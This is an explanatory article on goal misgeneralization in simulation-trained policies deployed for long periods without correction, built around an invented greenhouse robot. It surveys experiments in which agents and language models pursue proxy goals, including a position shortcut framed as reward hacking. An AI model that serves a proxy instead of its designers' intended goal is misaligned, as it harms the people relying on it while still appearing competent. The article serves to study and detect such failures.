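# Goal robustness of simulation-trained policies in long deployment without corrective feedback

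## What changes in a long deployment that nobody corrects

Goal robustness is the extent to which a trained decision-making system keeps serving its designers' purpose when conditions differ from those of its training. It matters most when engineers train a system in a simulator, deploy it for months or years, and cannot correct it afterwards. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) gives the example of a rover on a long Mars mission. Training can only approximate Mars, the rover will meet unexpected terrain and weather, and its parts will degrade. Such a system can fail by losing its skill, or it can stay skilful but bring about something nobody wanted, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The second kind of failure is hard to notice from a distance because the system still looks competent.

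### Reinforcement learning, with a watering robot

Developers often train systems of this sort with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment has a state, which is everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, usually a partial and noisy view of that state, and responds with an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a new observation. The policy is the trained rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

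In an invented example, a robot must water the plants in a greenhouse for a year, making one decision a minute. The number of decisions in a run is its horizon, H, which here is 525,600. The designers' intended goal is for the robot to water dry plants. In training they express this goal as a reward, a number that follows each action, which is one point whenever water reaches a dry plant and zero otherwise. They train the policy in simulated greenhouses where the sun dries the pots nearest the glass first, so the dry plants are nearly always by the south window. "Water the plants by the south window" is therefore a proxy goal, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not everywhere. If a heater is put against the north wall in December, the robot would water different plants under the two goals. A situation like this, where pursuing the proxy goal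 does badly by the intended one, is called a distinguishing situation.

Training raises the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy points out that setting γ = 1 − 1/T amounts to expecting about T more steps. At one decision a minute, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 minutes, and watering a plant this time tomorrow counts for about one two-millionth as much as watering it now. A one-year horizon would require a γ of about 0.999998. A policy can therefore earn an excellent return in training even though that return doesn't reflect damage that takes weeks to appear.

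The training distribution is the range of situations the simulator produces and how often it produces each. Distribution shift is any later departure from it. Designers can widen the range by training on many randomly varied simulated greenhouses (domain randomization), but some difference from reality will remain. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) groups these differences by the part of the control loop they affect. Real cameras give noisier observations, real valves respond late to an action, real soil dries at a different rate, and a reward written with the simulator in mind may leave out cases its designer never encountered.

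Da and colleagues measure the resulting gap as performance in the simulator minus performance in the real world. But a weak pump in the real greenhouse would lower any policy's score, however good. A fairer measure is how much return the policy loses compared with the best policy for the same real greenhouse, and "sim-to-real gap" has that meaning from here on. A shortfall from the best return possible in the same situation is generally called regret.

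### Observations are not corrections

Corrective feedback is a signal that changes the policy, or overrides its action, because the behaviour departed from the intended goal. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, study a plain form of it, in which a person watches a robot learn a task and takes over when it goes wrong. If g is the probability that the person steps in, the robot's behaviour follows the mixture

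g·π_h + (1 − g)·π_θ

where π_h stands for the person's choice of action and π_θ for the policy's. The override works at once, and the training algorithm then uses the corrected steps to update the weights. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) the two effects come further apart in time. A spoken command immediately replaces the output of the robot's high-level policy, and the system stores the command for later fine-tuning.

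Ordinary observations don't correct a policy's goal. Suppose a watering robot's camera passes over a wilting plant on the north bench. The image contains all the information needed to pursue the intended goal. But if training produced a policy that uses the south window as its cue, the policy maps this image to "drive on". Neither this image nor the next ten thousand like it will change that mapping.

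"Feedback" is ambiguous here because control engineers also use it for sensor readings. Both senses apply to the nearest real counterpart to the invented robot, a gantry robot described in *Can Machines Garden?* (Adebola, Parikh and colleagues, 2023). It tended half of a planter bed in a Berkeley greenhouse through two 60-day cycles, while professional horticulturalists tended the other half. The robot's half had comparable leaf cover and plant diversity, and used 37% less water in one cycle and 44% less in the other. Because a fixed watering schedule depends on steady sunlight, temperature and humidity, the team switched late in the second cycle to "closed-loop" irrigation, in which six soil sensors uploaded readings every thirty minutes and a server worked out whether to open the valve. Those readings are observations, which can change whether the valve opens but not the rule for opening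 it. The corrective feedback came from people, who cut some branches by hand, moved cutting points that the system had selected, and adjusted the angle and depth of the pruning tool. The garden's good results therefore come from attended runs, each two months long, in spring and summer.

Having a person present does not guarantee the right correction either. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while rather than after a single poor action, and their corrections were often worse than what a well-trained reference policy would have done. This is a little worrying for proxy goals, because a robot moving briskly from one window plant to the next does not look stalled, and a supervisor with this habit might leave it alone. The experiment did not test that case, since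 its robots were attempting the right task and struggling with it.

A bound from Paul Christiano's post *low stakes alignment* gives a rough estimate of what a long run loses without correction. The post considers systems in which no small group of decisions matters much and developers keep retraining on the situations that arise. After a shift, such a system behaves poorly for a while and then adapts, so the total harm stays small. The target is a shortfall of order ρk√T over T decisions, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before training catches up. Christiano can show this only for convex losses (a mathematically well-behaved class that excludes neural networks), argues informally that something similar should hold more widely, and assumes an objective that scores decisions correctly. Even if all of this holds, the size of the bound depends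 on k. If the designers retrain the watering robot every night, k is 1,440. In an unattended run, a period of deployment with no corrective feedback, k is at least the whole horizon of 525,600 decisions. The bound then exceeds ρT, the most harm that T decisions could do in any case, so it provides no guarantee.

### The world, the body and the policy

In Murphy's account of an agent, three things change over time: the state of the environment, the agent's internal state or memory, and the weights of its policy. For a machine in the field, it helps to divide the environment further into the outside world and the machine's own body, because a worn part goes wherever the machine goes and can alter both what the machine senses and what its actions do. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise lists wear and tear separately from changed surroundings and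 changed objects.

**The world** changes with the seasons, the layout and the actions of other agents. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes how Lyft matches drivers to riders. Demand varies with the hour, the season and events such as concerts. Each match also moves a driver, which changes the supply of drivers for the next decision. In the greenhouse, someone moves a bench, or the winter sun comes in lower. Meanwhile, the plants the robot neglects grow drier and the ones it overwaters may rot, so after some months the policy is acting in conditions it has partly created.

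**The body** wears out. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a toy problem, the Rusting Pendulum, in which a motor must swing a rod upright and hold it there while friction in the joint grows over a single run of 250,000 steps. They saved copies of a learning policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further updates. The later copies did as well as the policy that kept learning on an ordinary pendulum, but they got worse on the rusting one, because a policy trained at low friction had never learned the larger torques that a stiff joint needs. The same pattern appeared across 30 repetitions. However, the policy that kept learning received a reward at every step. Behdin and colleagues limit their case for continual learning to deployments that still provide a trustworthy reward, and they concede that without any reward "there is nothing to learn from." They also note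 that an ageing sensor can corrupt the learning signal.

**The policy** can change too, most obviously through its weights. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab, a code-completion system, repeats a cycle of deployment, data collection and retraining every one and a half to two hours. A frozen policy, whose weights no longer change, may still drift in its behaviour because its memory or context (the record of earlier steps that it takes as input) keeps growing. Murphy observes that an agent typically resets its internal state at the start of each training episode. If the simulated greenhouse runs for one day per episode, the memory never covers more than 1,440 steps in training. During the real year nobody resets it, and by the second morning it holds a longer history than any in the simulator.

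Behdin and colleagues note that the people in charge may also come to want something else. A policy that nobody can reach cannot be updated to match their new goal. In the greenhouse example, the intended goal is assumed to stay fixed for the year.

### Why a year is more than one shift

Much of the theory assumes a single break between training and deployment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes two distinct phases for simplicity, and the formula of Da and colleagues compares one simulator with one real world. This is enough to explain what a shift is, but it leaves out most of what happens over a year of deployment.

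The changes happen on different timescales. Daylight varies over each day and over the year, friction only increases, and a bench can be moved overnight. Two tests run a year apart, both in June, would have the same sunlight and miss December's conditions. Changes also coincide. Low winter light, a scratched lens and a memory holding several months of history may each be harmless alone, but together they produce inputs that no separate test covered.

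They also require different things of the policy. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift, in which new observations appear but the right response to the old ones stays the same, from real drift, in which the same observation comes to need a different action. In the greenhouse, a new variety of pot is virtual drift, while a half-clogged valve is real drift because the same view of the same dry plant now requires a longer opening. A frozen policy may handle the new pots, but it can deal with the valve only if something in its observations or memory reveals the clog and training taught it to respond.

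Slow change is also easy to miss. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for detecting shifts in data, warns that gradual degradation may go unnoticed until somebody revises the model, and that random test splits can overstate robustness by mixing old and recent data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks of change over time for taking only static snapshots. *Drift Happens* (2026) goes partly beyond snapshots by training on data up to a given date and testing on many periods before and after it. It reports that the features that most improve accuracy within the training period are the first to degrade as the data drifts. These results concern models that make predictions rather than policies that act, so they apply here only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying because nearness to the south window is also a feature that helps during training and is tied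 to the training conditions.

### What it means to say that a policy has a goal

Here, a policy's goal means the objective that best predicts what the policy does, which implies nothing about inner experience. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure.

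Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The hypothesis is that the mouse is after the cheese, with whatever level of competence best fits its moves. The score is how much better this hypothesis predicts the moves than a coin toss does. If the mouse heads toward the cheese 80% of the time, the average log-probability of its moves is −0.50 under the hypothesis and −0.69 under the coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always heads toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

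The same arithmetic applies to the greenhouse robot. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a dry plant and a moist one, only one of which is by the south window, and always waters the one by the window. If the window plant is the dry one 99% of the time in training, "it waters plants by the south window" scores 0.69 and "it waters dry plants" scores 0.64. A designer looking at the training record could reasonably dismiss the difference. If the real greenhouse then dries out evenly, so that the window plant is the dry one only half the time, the window hypothesis still scores 0.69 but the intended goal scores zero, even though the policy has not changed.

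MacDermott and colleagues point out that a policy that reliably does the worst thing by some objective scores as high on their measure as one that reliably does the best, so one also has to check whether the policy is maximizing or minimizing the objective. Their experiments are small, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that a similar earlier test, which estimates whether a system is better described as an "agent" or a "device", had been tried only in small gridworlds. It is too early to expect such methods to identify a large policy's goal.

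Ngo and colleagues use a more demanding notion, in which a policy has internally represented goals when it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The behavioural sense does not require the policy to represent or predict outcomes. A crude reflex that opens the valve near bright glass counts as pursuing the south-window goal if that description best predicts the policy's behaviour.

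*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that no measure of this kind is objective, because it measures only how well a model fits a system. That seems right, and it is mostly tolerable for an operator, who wants to know what the robot will do next winter. But the result depends on which objectives somebody thought to compare. "Water whatever stands in the brightest light" might fit the training record just as well as "water the plants by the south window", and the two would lead to different behavior only when someone left a lamp on over the north bench.

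## Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

If half of the greenhouse has wilted by January, the operator knows that the return is low but not why. The robot may have lost its skill and be bumping into benches or missing the pots, or it may drive and water as well as ever while pursuing a proxy goal. The return can be equally low in both cases, so telling them apart takes a definition and a test.

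### Two definitions, and a case that divides them

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally defined goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. It builds on a distinction in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) between two ways of predicting a system. Treating the system as a device means writing down a rule from inputs to outputs, while treating it as an agent means naming a reward and assuming that the system acts to obtain it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, but a strong Go-playing network is easier to predict as an agent, because "it tries to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

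Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the policy observed and did. The two hypotheses give it the probabilities

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

where R runs over possible rewards, d runs over possible devices, and η is the weight each has before anyone has seen the behaviour. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each R, so the same calculation suggests which goal the policy is serving.

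Langosco and colleagues tested this on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that went straight to the goal's old location and ignored the new one had an average negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. Lower values indicate a better fit, so these paths almost certainly came from agents. Paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route scored 72 and 69, respectively, and had about a 7% probability of coming from an agent. The definition separated the two failures cleanly in this test, but it requires a sensible list of candidate rewards, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

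Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system and adds a condition. In the new setting, the system's behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one, and the system must also be capable of achieving the intended one. They count a system as capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well quickly compared with learning it from scratch. They call this account of capability provisional.

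The two definitions can classify the greenhouse robot differently. In the simulator the dry plants nearly always stood by the south window, so the network may never have had to learn what a dry plant looks like. In December the heater dries out the north bench, and the robot goes on skilfully watering moist plants by the window. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, since the reward is low and the south-window goal explains the trajectories well. Shah and colleagues would agree if an hour of fine-tuning taught the network to recognize dry plants, but would call it a capability failure if that took as long as training from scratch. Their toy example is a flight-booking assistant that weighs cost, stops and night travel. Changing the weights could make it book the most expensive flight, but not the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for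 daytime legs.

This mixed case may be common in practice, because a policy that can rely on a proxy doesn't need to learn whatever the intended goal would have required. Langosco and colleagues' verdict better predicts the robot's next behavior, which is to keep flooding the south bench, while the condition that Shah and colleagues add is more useful for estimating how much work a repair will take. It seems best to count the case as goal misgeneralization and record the missing skill as a separate finding.

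The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction when a policy is very simple. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's example of a thermostat, which is about as easy to describe by a rule (heat when the room is too cold) as by a goal (keep the room near the set temperature). The reflex that opens the valve near bright glass is similar, so whether the agent mixture beats the device mixture depends on the prior weights. Shah and colleagues, however, compare goals only with other goals and could still find that the reflex serves the wrong goal.

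### The game experiments

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on modified versions of Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with automatically generated levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies. Training on 100,000 varied levels had made the agent's skill robust but had not reliably taught it to seek the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further.

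Counting coins would have hidden much of this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent picked up the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only moved and jumped right picked it up in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at staying alive. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, the agent earned nearly the same reward.

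In the first of two maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues always put the reward, a piece of cheese, in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's training position within a region around that corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep relying on a proxy that is often slightly wrong during training.

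In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). If the designers wanted it to reach a line rather than a yellow object, it had learned the wrong goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that part of the apparent preference in this result could have been a problem of visibility. When the picture was shrunk to the size the agent received, the line vanished about half of the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, some agents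 chose the line and others the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. The image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. The agents that chose the green line had probably happened to detect the target through the green channel. In a further batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

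Operators need to test the exact policy they will deploy, because another policy from the same training procedure may have the same score but a different goal.

Langosco and colleagues also built Keys and Chests, in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

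Their last finding is that the CoinRun agent's two components learned different goals. The actor is the policy, and the critic guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward will follow from each state. Across 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it and kept going right every time it got there (n = 114). The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right. Inferring the policy's behavior from the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer.

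Shah and colleagues add an experiment that bears directly on long runs. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are nearly always about, and then let it run for 200. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. Nobody had changed the environment. The longer run, and the agent's own success, had produced conditions that training never contained. (Their Tree Gridworld shows something similar in an agent that keeps learning.)

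### The same pattern in current robots and language models

Langosco and colleagues trained small agents, each for about 30 hours on one graphics processor, in games they had designed to provoke the failure. Similar results now exist for much larger systems.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They changed only the instruction in each scene, to name another object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four policies directed 86.5% to 98.3% of their attempts at the object in the original instruction, and 0.5% to 13.0% at the object in the new one. On real robots, π0.5 completed the old task in 74.2% of trials and the new one in 5.8%, while GR00T N1.7 completed the old task in 90.8% and the new one in 3.3%.

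The robots clearly moved competently. The policies also responded to language, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on one group of tasks from 98% to 12%. Simple classifiers could also identify the requested object from the networks' internal activity with high accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trace the problem to training data in which each scene is paired with one task, so the scene alone is enough to predict what to do. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes the same reliance on visual cues instead of the instruction, and reduces it by removing the cues during training.

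A robot can also show both failures at once. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a compact policy to grasp a named object among five. Each object appeared in three regions of the table during training, and in the other two only at test time. In the new regions, success fell from 44% to 0%. The arm grasped any object in 31% of trials, down from 57%, and ended near the named object in 2%, down from 100%. The policy lost some of its grasping skill and almost all of its ability to choose the right target. It had probably learned to use location as a proxy for the named object, but this isn't established, because Emukpere and colleagues didn't measure how often the arm went to places where that object had stood during training.

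*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a case that is harder to classify. With the salad dressing gone from the scene, the robot arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. That could be a goal (grasp at this place) or a memorized movement. Starting the arm from an unusual position would help distinguish the two, because a policy with a location goal would correct its path, while a memorized movement would end up somewhere else.

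Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate. On a test with shuffled options, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A about 99% of the time and scored 26%, which is roughly chance. The same model trained on shuffled options scored 67%. The models' written reasoning helps show whether they could still solve the problems. For a 3-billion-parameter version, a judging model found that in 66% of answers the reasoning supported the right option but the model chose a wrong one. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, found this in 19% of answers. The two largest Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly avoided the shortcut.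 The experiment shows that an accurate reward can produce a wrong goal in a language model, but not how often this happens in the strongest models now in use, which are much larger than those tested.

### Why training produces proxies

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, because otherwise the policy tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail in new levels. There must also be a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends on whether the proxy or the intended goal is easier to learn.

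When the proxy and the intended goal are perfectly correlated in training, the reward does not push the policy away from the proxy. Every adjustment that made the CoinRun agent better at reaching the right-hand end also made it better at reaching the coin. A few exceptions to the correlation may not change this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can come close to the best average return in training and still misgeneralize.

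Proxies also tend to use simpler features. An agent can move right without recognizing a coin. In the greenhouse, the window is a large bright rectangle that stays in one place, while dryness shows in small changes in leaf and soil. And some proxies are denser, meaning the policy achieves them more often than the intended goal. In Keys and Chests, the agent probably learned to collect keys because it picked them up often and doing so usually led to reward later.

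Which feature counts as simple depends on the network and its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. Shape influenced these agents' later choices more than colour did, the reverse of what the gem experiment would suggest. After the second stage, agents were also still somewhat drawn to features of the first target. If the greenhouse robot began as a policy for patrolling windows, some of that goal could survive its training in watering, and the designers would not find it by studying the watering simulator alone.

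### Why the training record cannot identify the reward

It might seem that enough footage of the robot in training would reveal its goal. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour, shows why it wouldn't. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known theorem. A policy π is optimal for the reward R in a given environment exactly when, for every action a,

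(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a are matrices of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that taking action a instead of the policy's choice at one step never increases the expected return. Each such condition rules out some rewards, but a whole region of them remains. That region always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal for it.

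Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh use the term experimental unidentifiability for the harmful kind, where two rewards both make the observed behaviour optimal in one environment but make different behaviour optimal elsewhere. The difference can be large, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a flight-booking assistant whose user, Alice, twice chose a non-stop night flight. Weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night travel explain both choices. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also explain them, but an assistant with those weights will look for expensive flights at night.

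Once the policy's response to every training situation has been recorded, more recordings of the same situations add no new constraints on the reward. Observing the policy in a different environment does, because the reward must then satisfy the inequalities from both environments. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the dynamics freely needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to remove the experimental ambiguity. An experimenter can't choose the dynamics of a real greenhouse freely, but can come fairly close in a simulator.

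The proof assumes that the policy is optimal for some reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) warn in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong assumption about how behaviour relates to reward can lead to a wrong inference. A robot whose arm sticks on the left will water mostly plants on the right, and an observer who assumes the robot is competent would mistake this for its goal. Any test for goals therefore needs a separate check of skill.

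### A test that separates the two failures

The procedure is therefore to list candidate proxies, build situations that distinguish each one from the intended goal, check competence separately, and then score which goal the behaviour serves.

The list should start with whatever stayed constant or varied together in training, such as positions, colours, lighting, times of day, intermediate steps and the behaviour of other agents. It should also include competing descriptions of the same proxy. Langosco and colleagues could tell "move right" from "go to the wall" only because they thought of making the wall permeable. For the greenhouse robot, reasonable candidates are the south window, the brightest light, and the pots it watered the day before. No such list is complete. For example, few designers would have thought to include "whatever shows up in the green channel".

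One situation rarely separates all the possible goals. The heater by the north wall separates the intended goal from the window and the light, but telling those two apart requires adding a lamp over moist plants in the middle of the greenhouse. Repeating the test with positions swapped also helps. Mishra and colleagues did this with a question that offered a harmful option and an honest one. Their most susceptible model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was in position A and in none when it was in position B, so the model was following position rather than content.

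Checking competence requires an equally difficult situation in which both goals call for the same action. In the simulator, the designers can move the window to the north wall, so that the dry plants on the north bench stand beside it. A robot that waters them has shown that it can reach that bench, aim and open the valve there. If it fails, the unfamiliar layout may be the cause, so a second version is worth trying, for instance with dry plants by the south window and the same winter light.

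Suppose the designers run 100 trials of each kind. In the separating trials, the robot carries enough water for one plant and can reach either a dry plant on the north bench or a moist one by the south window. The table gives invented results for three robots.

| Robot | Competence trials: dry plant watered | Separating trials: dry north plant | Separating trials: moist south plant | Separating trials: neither |
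|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 96 | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong goal | 96 | 3 | 93 | 4 |
| Lost skill | 22 | 12 | 10 | 78 |

The competence trials identify the robot that has lost its skill, but they give the same result for the successful robot and the one with the wrong goal. Running more of these trials, or adding more months of smooth driving, gives the designers further evidence of lasting skill, which both of those robots have. Only the separating trials provide evidence about a robot's goal.

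Real results will be less clear. A robot that passes the competence trials but splits evenly between the two plants is probably following a cue that isn't on the list, such as distance. A robot that waters the south plants perfectly but still fails when the window is moved north may be the mixed case described earlier. Briefly fine-tuning a copy of it on the north bench would show how much of the skill is missing.

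Preference scores also need to account for objects an agent reaches by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent on its way to one object stepped on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. Scores for a greenhouse robot that drips as it drives would need a similar correction. They measured competence separately by episode length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

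### Is a "wrong goal" only a feature error?

A sceptic could object that the word "goal" is unnecessary here and only renames an error of perception, since the CoinRun agent didn't use the coin as a feature and the gem-seeking agents relied on a colour channel. Shah and colleagues themselves extend the term to image classifiers, including one that labelled any animal on snow a wolf.

Much of this is correct. A feature error often causes the wrong goal, and for a thermostat-like reflex or the arm that grasps at air, the choice of description makes little difference. But for more capable policies, describing the goal helps predict behavior. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require the choices to be that consistent.

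The two failures also lead to different kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert partner it could follow. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. Doing nothing in this game usually scores about 0 or 1. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it expertly, collected repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could observe its past rewards throughout, but it did not use them to change course. In the greenhouse, a robot that has lost its skill leaves plants dry, while a robot with the wrong goal leaves the north bench dry and also drowns plants on the south bench, drowning more of them if it drives well.

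They also need different repairs. For a lost skill, the operator can clean the lens or replace the pump, and the designers can train the next policy with worn parts. A wrong goal requires training in which following the proxy no longer earns reward, as in the 2% of CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin. More practice in the original greenhouses, with the dry plants still by the south window, would only make the robot better at reaching the window. After retraining, the designers should repeat the separating trials in settings that the repair did not cover. When Mishra and colleagues retrained their models on shuffled answers for 200 steps, some recovered, but in two of its runs the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose option A for about 84% of questions on other subjects.

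## Varying the simulator so that skills survive a long run

Domain randomization is a well-developed defence against lost skill. Engineers train the policy in many different simulators, hoping that the real world will behave like one more variant. There is now a mathematical theory for estimating how much return a policy will lose over a run of a given length. The theory takes the reward as given, though, which limits what we can conclude from it about goals.

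### How domain randomization works

The engineers first adjust a simulator until it roughly matches measurements from the real robot. They then set a range for each parameter they are unsure of. For the greenhouse robot, these might be pump pressure, the delay before the valve opens, wheel grip, lens blur and how fast the soil dries. At the start of each training episode, a program draws a value for every parameter, and the policy works in that variant of the simulator until the episode ends. The policy does not receive the drawn values as input. Training raises the average return over all the variants, and the engineers then copy the policy onto the real robot without training it further.

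In symbols, let ξ be the list of drawn values, ν the distribution they come from, and V(π, ξ) the expected return of policy π in variant ξ. Training looks for

π_DR = arg max_π E_{ξ∼ν} [V(π, ξ)]

A policy can score well on this average in two ways. It can be cautious enough to perform tolerably in every variant, for instance by driving slowly enough for the worst grip in the range. Or, if it has a memory, it can use its early experience to work out which variant it is in and adjust.

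Randomizing the simulator's images can greatly reduce a network's error on real images, even when the network has no memory. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate a cube's orientation from camera pictures. Randomizing the training images raised its error in simulation from about 4 degrees to 6.5, but cut its error on real photographs from about 129 degrees to 7.8.

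### The robot hand and automatic ranges

That network was part of an OpenAI project in which a five-fingered robot hand learned, entirely in simulation, to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. In an earlier project, the company's researchers had spent months tuning the parameter ranges by hand, but this time an algorithm set them. It started with every parameter fixed at its measured value. It then repeatedly picked one parameter, set it to the edge of its current range, sampled the others from their ranges and counted how many goals the policy reached. The algorithm moved that edge outwards if the average count was above an upper threshold, and back if it was below a lower one. The ranges therefore grew about as fast as the policy could cope with them. By the end, simulated gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass between 36 and 158 grams.

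Akkaya and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of orientations, with a maximum of 50 successes. After equal training time, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand, so ranking the policies by their simulated results would have put the worse one first. Much longer training with still wider ranges raised the real-hand average to 32. On the Rubik's cube, the best policy averaged about 27 of the 43 moves that a thorough scramble requires, and completed all 43 in two of ten trials.

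One result is a small warning about long deployments. A policy from the team's earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes with the block on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when they ran it again with the same weights. They attributed the drop to changes made to the hand and its surroundings in the meantime. Each average comes from only about ten trials, but the drop is large.

The hand's policy was a recurrent network, which has a memory because it carries an internal state from one step to the next. To find out what the memory did, the researchers froze the network's weights and ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When they erased the internal state partway through, flips became slower and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint partway through, failures jumped and then gradually declined.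 Simple classifiers predicted from the internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy after a few seconds of handling. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, possibly because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

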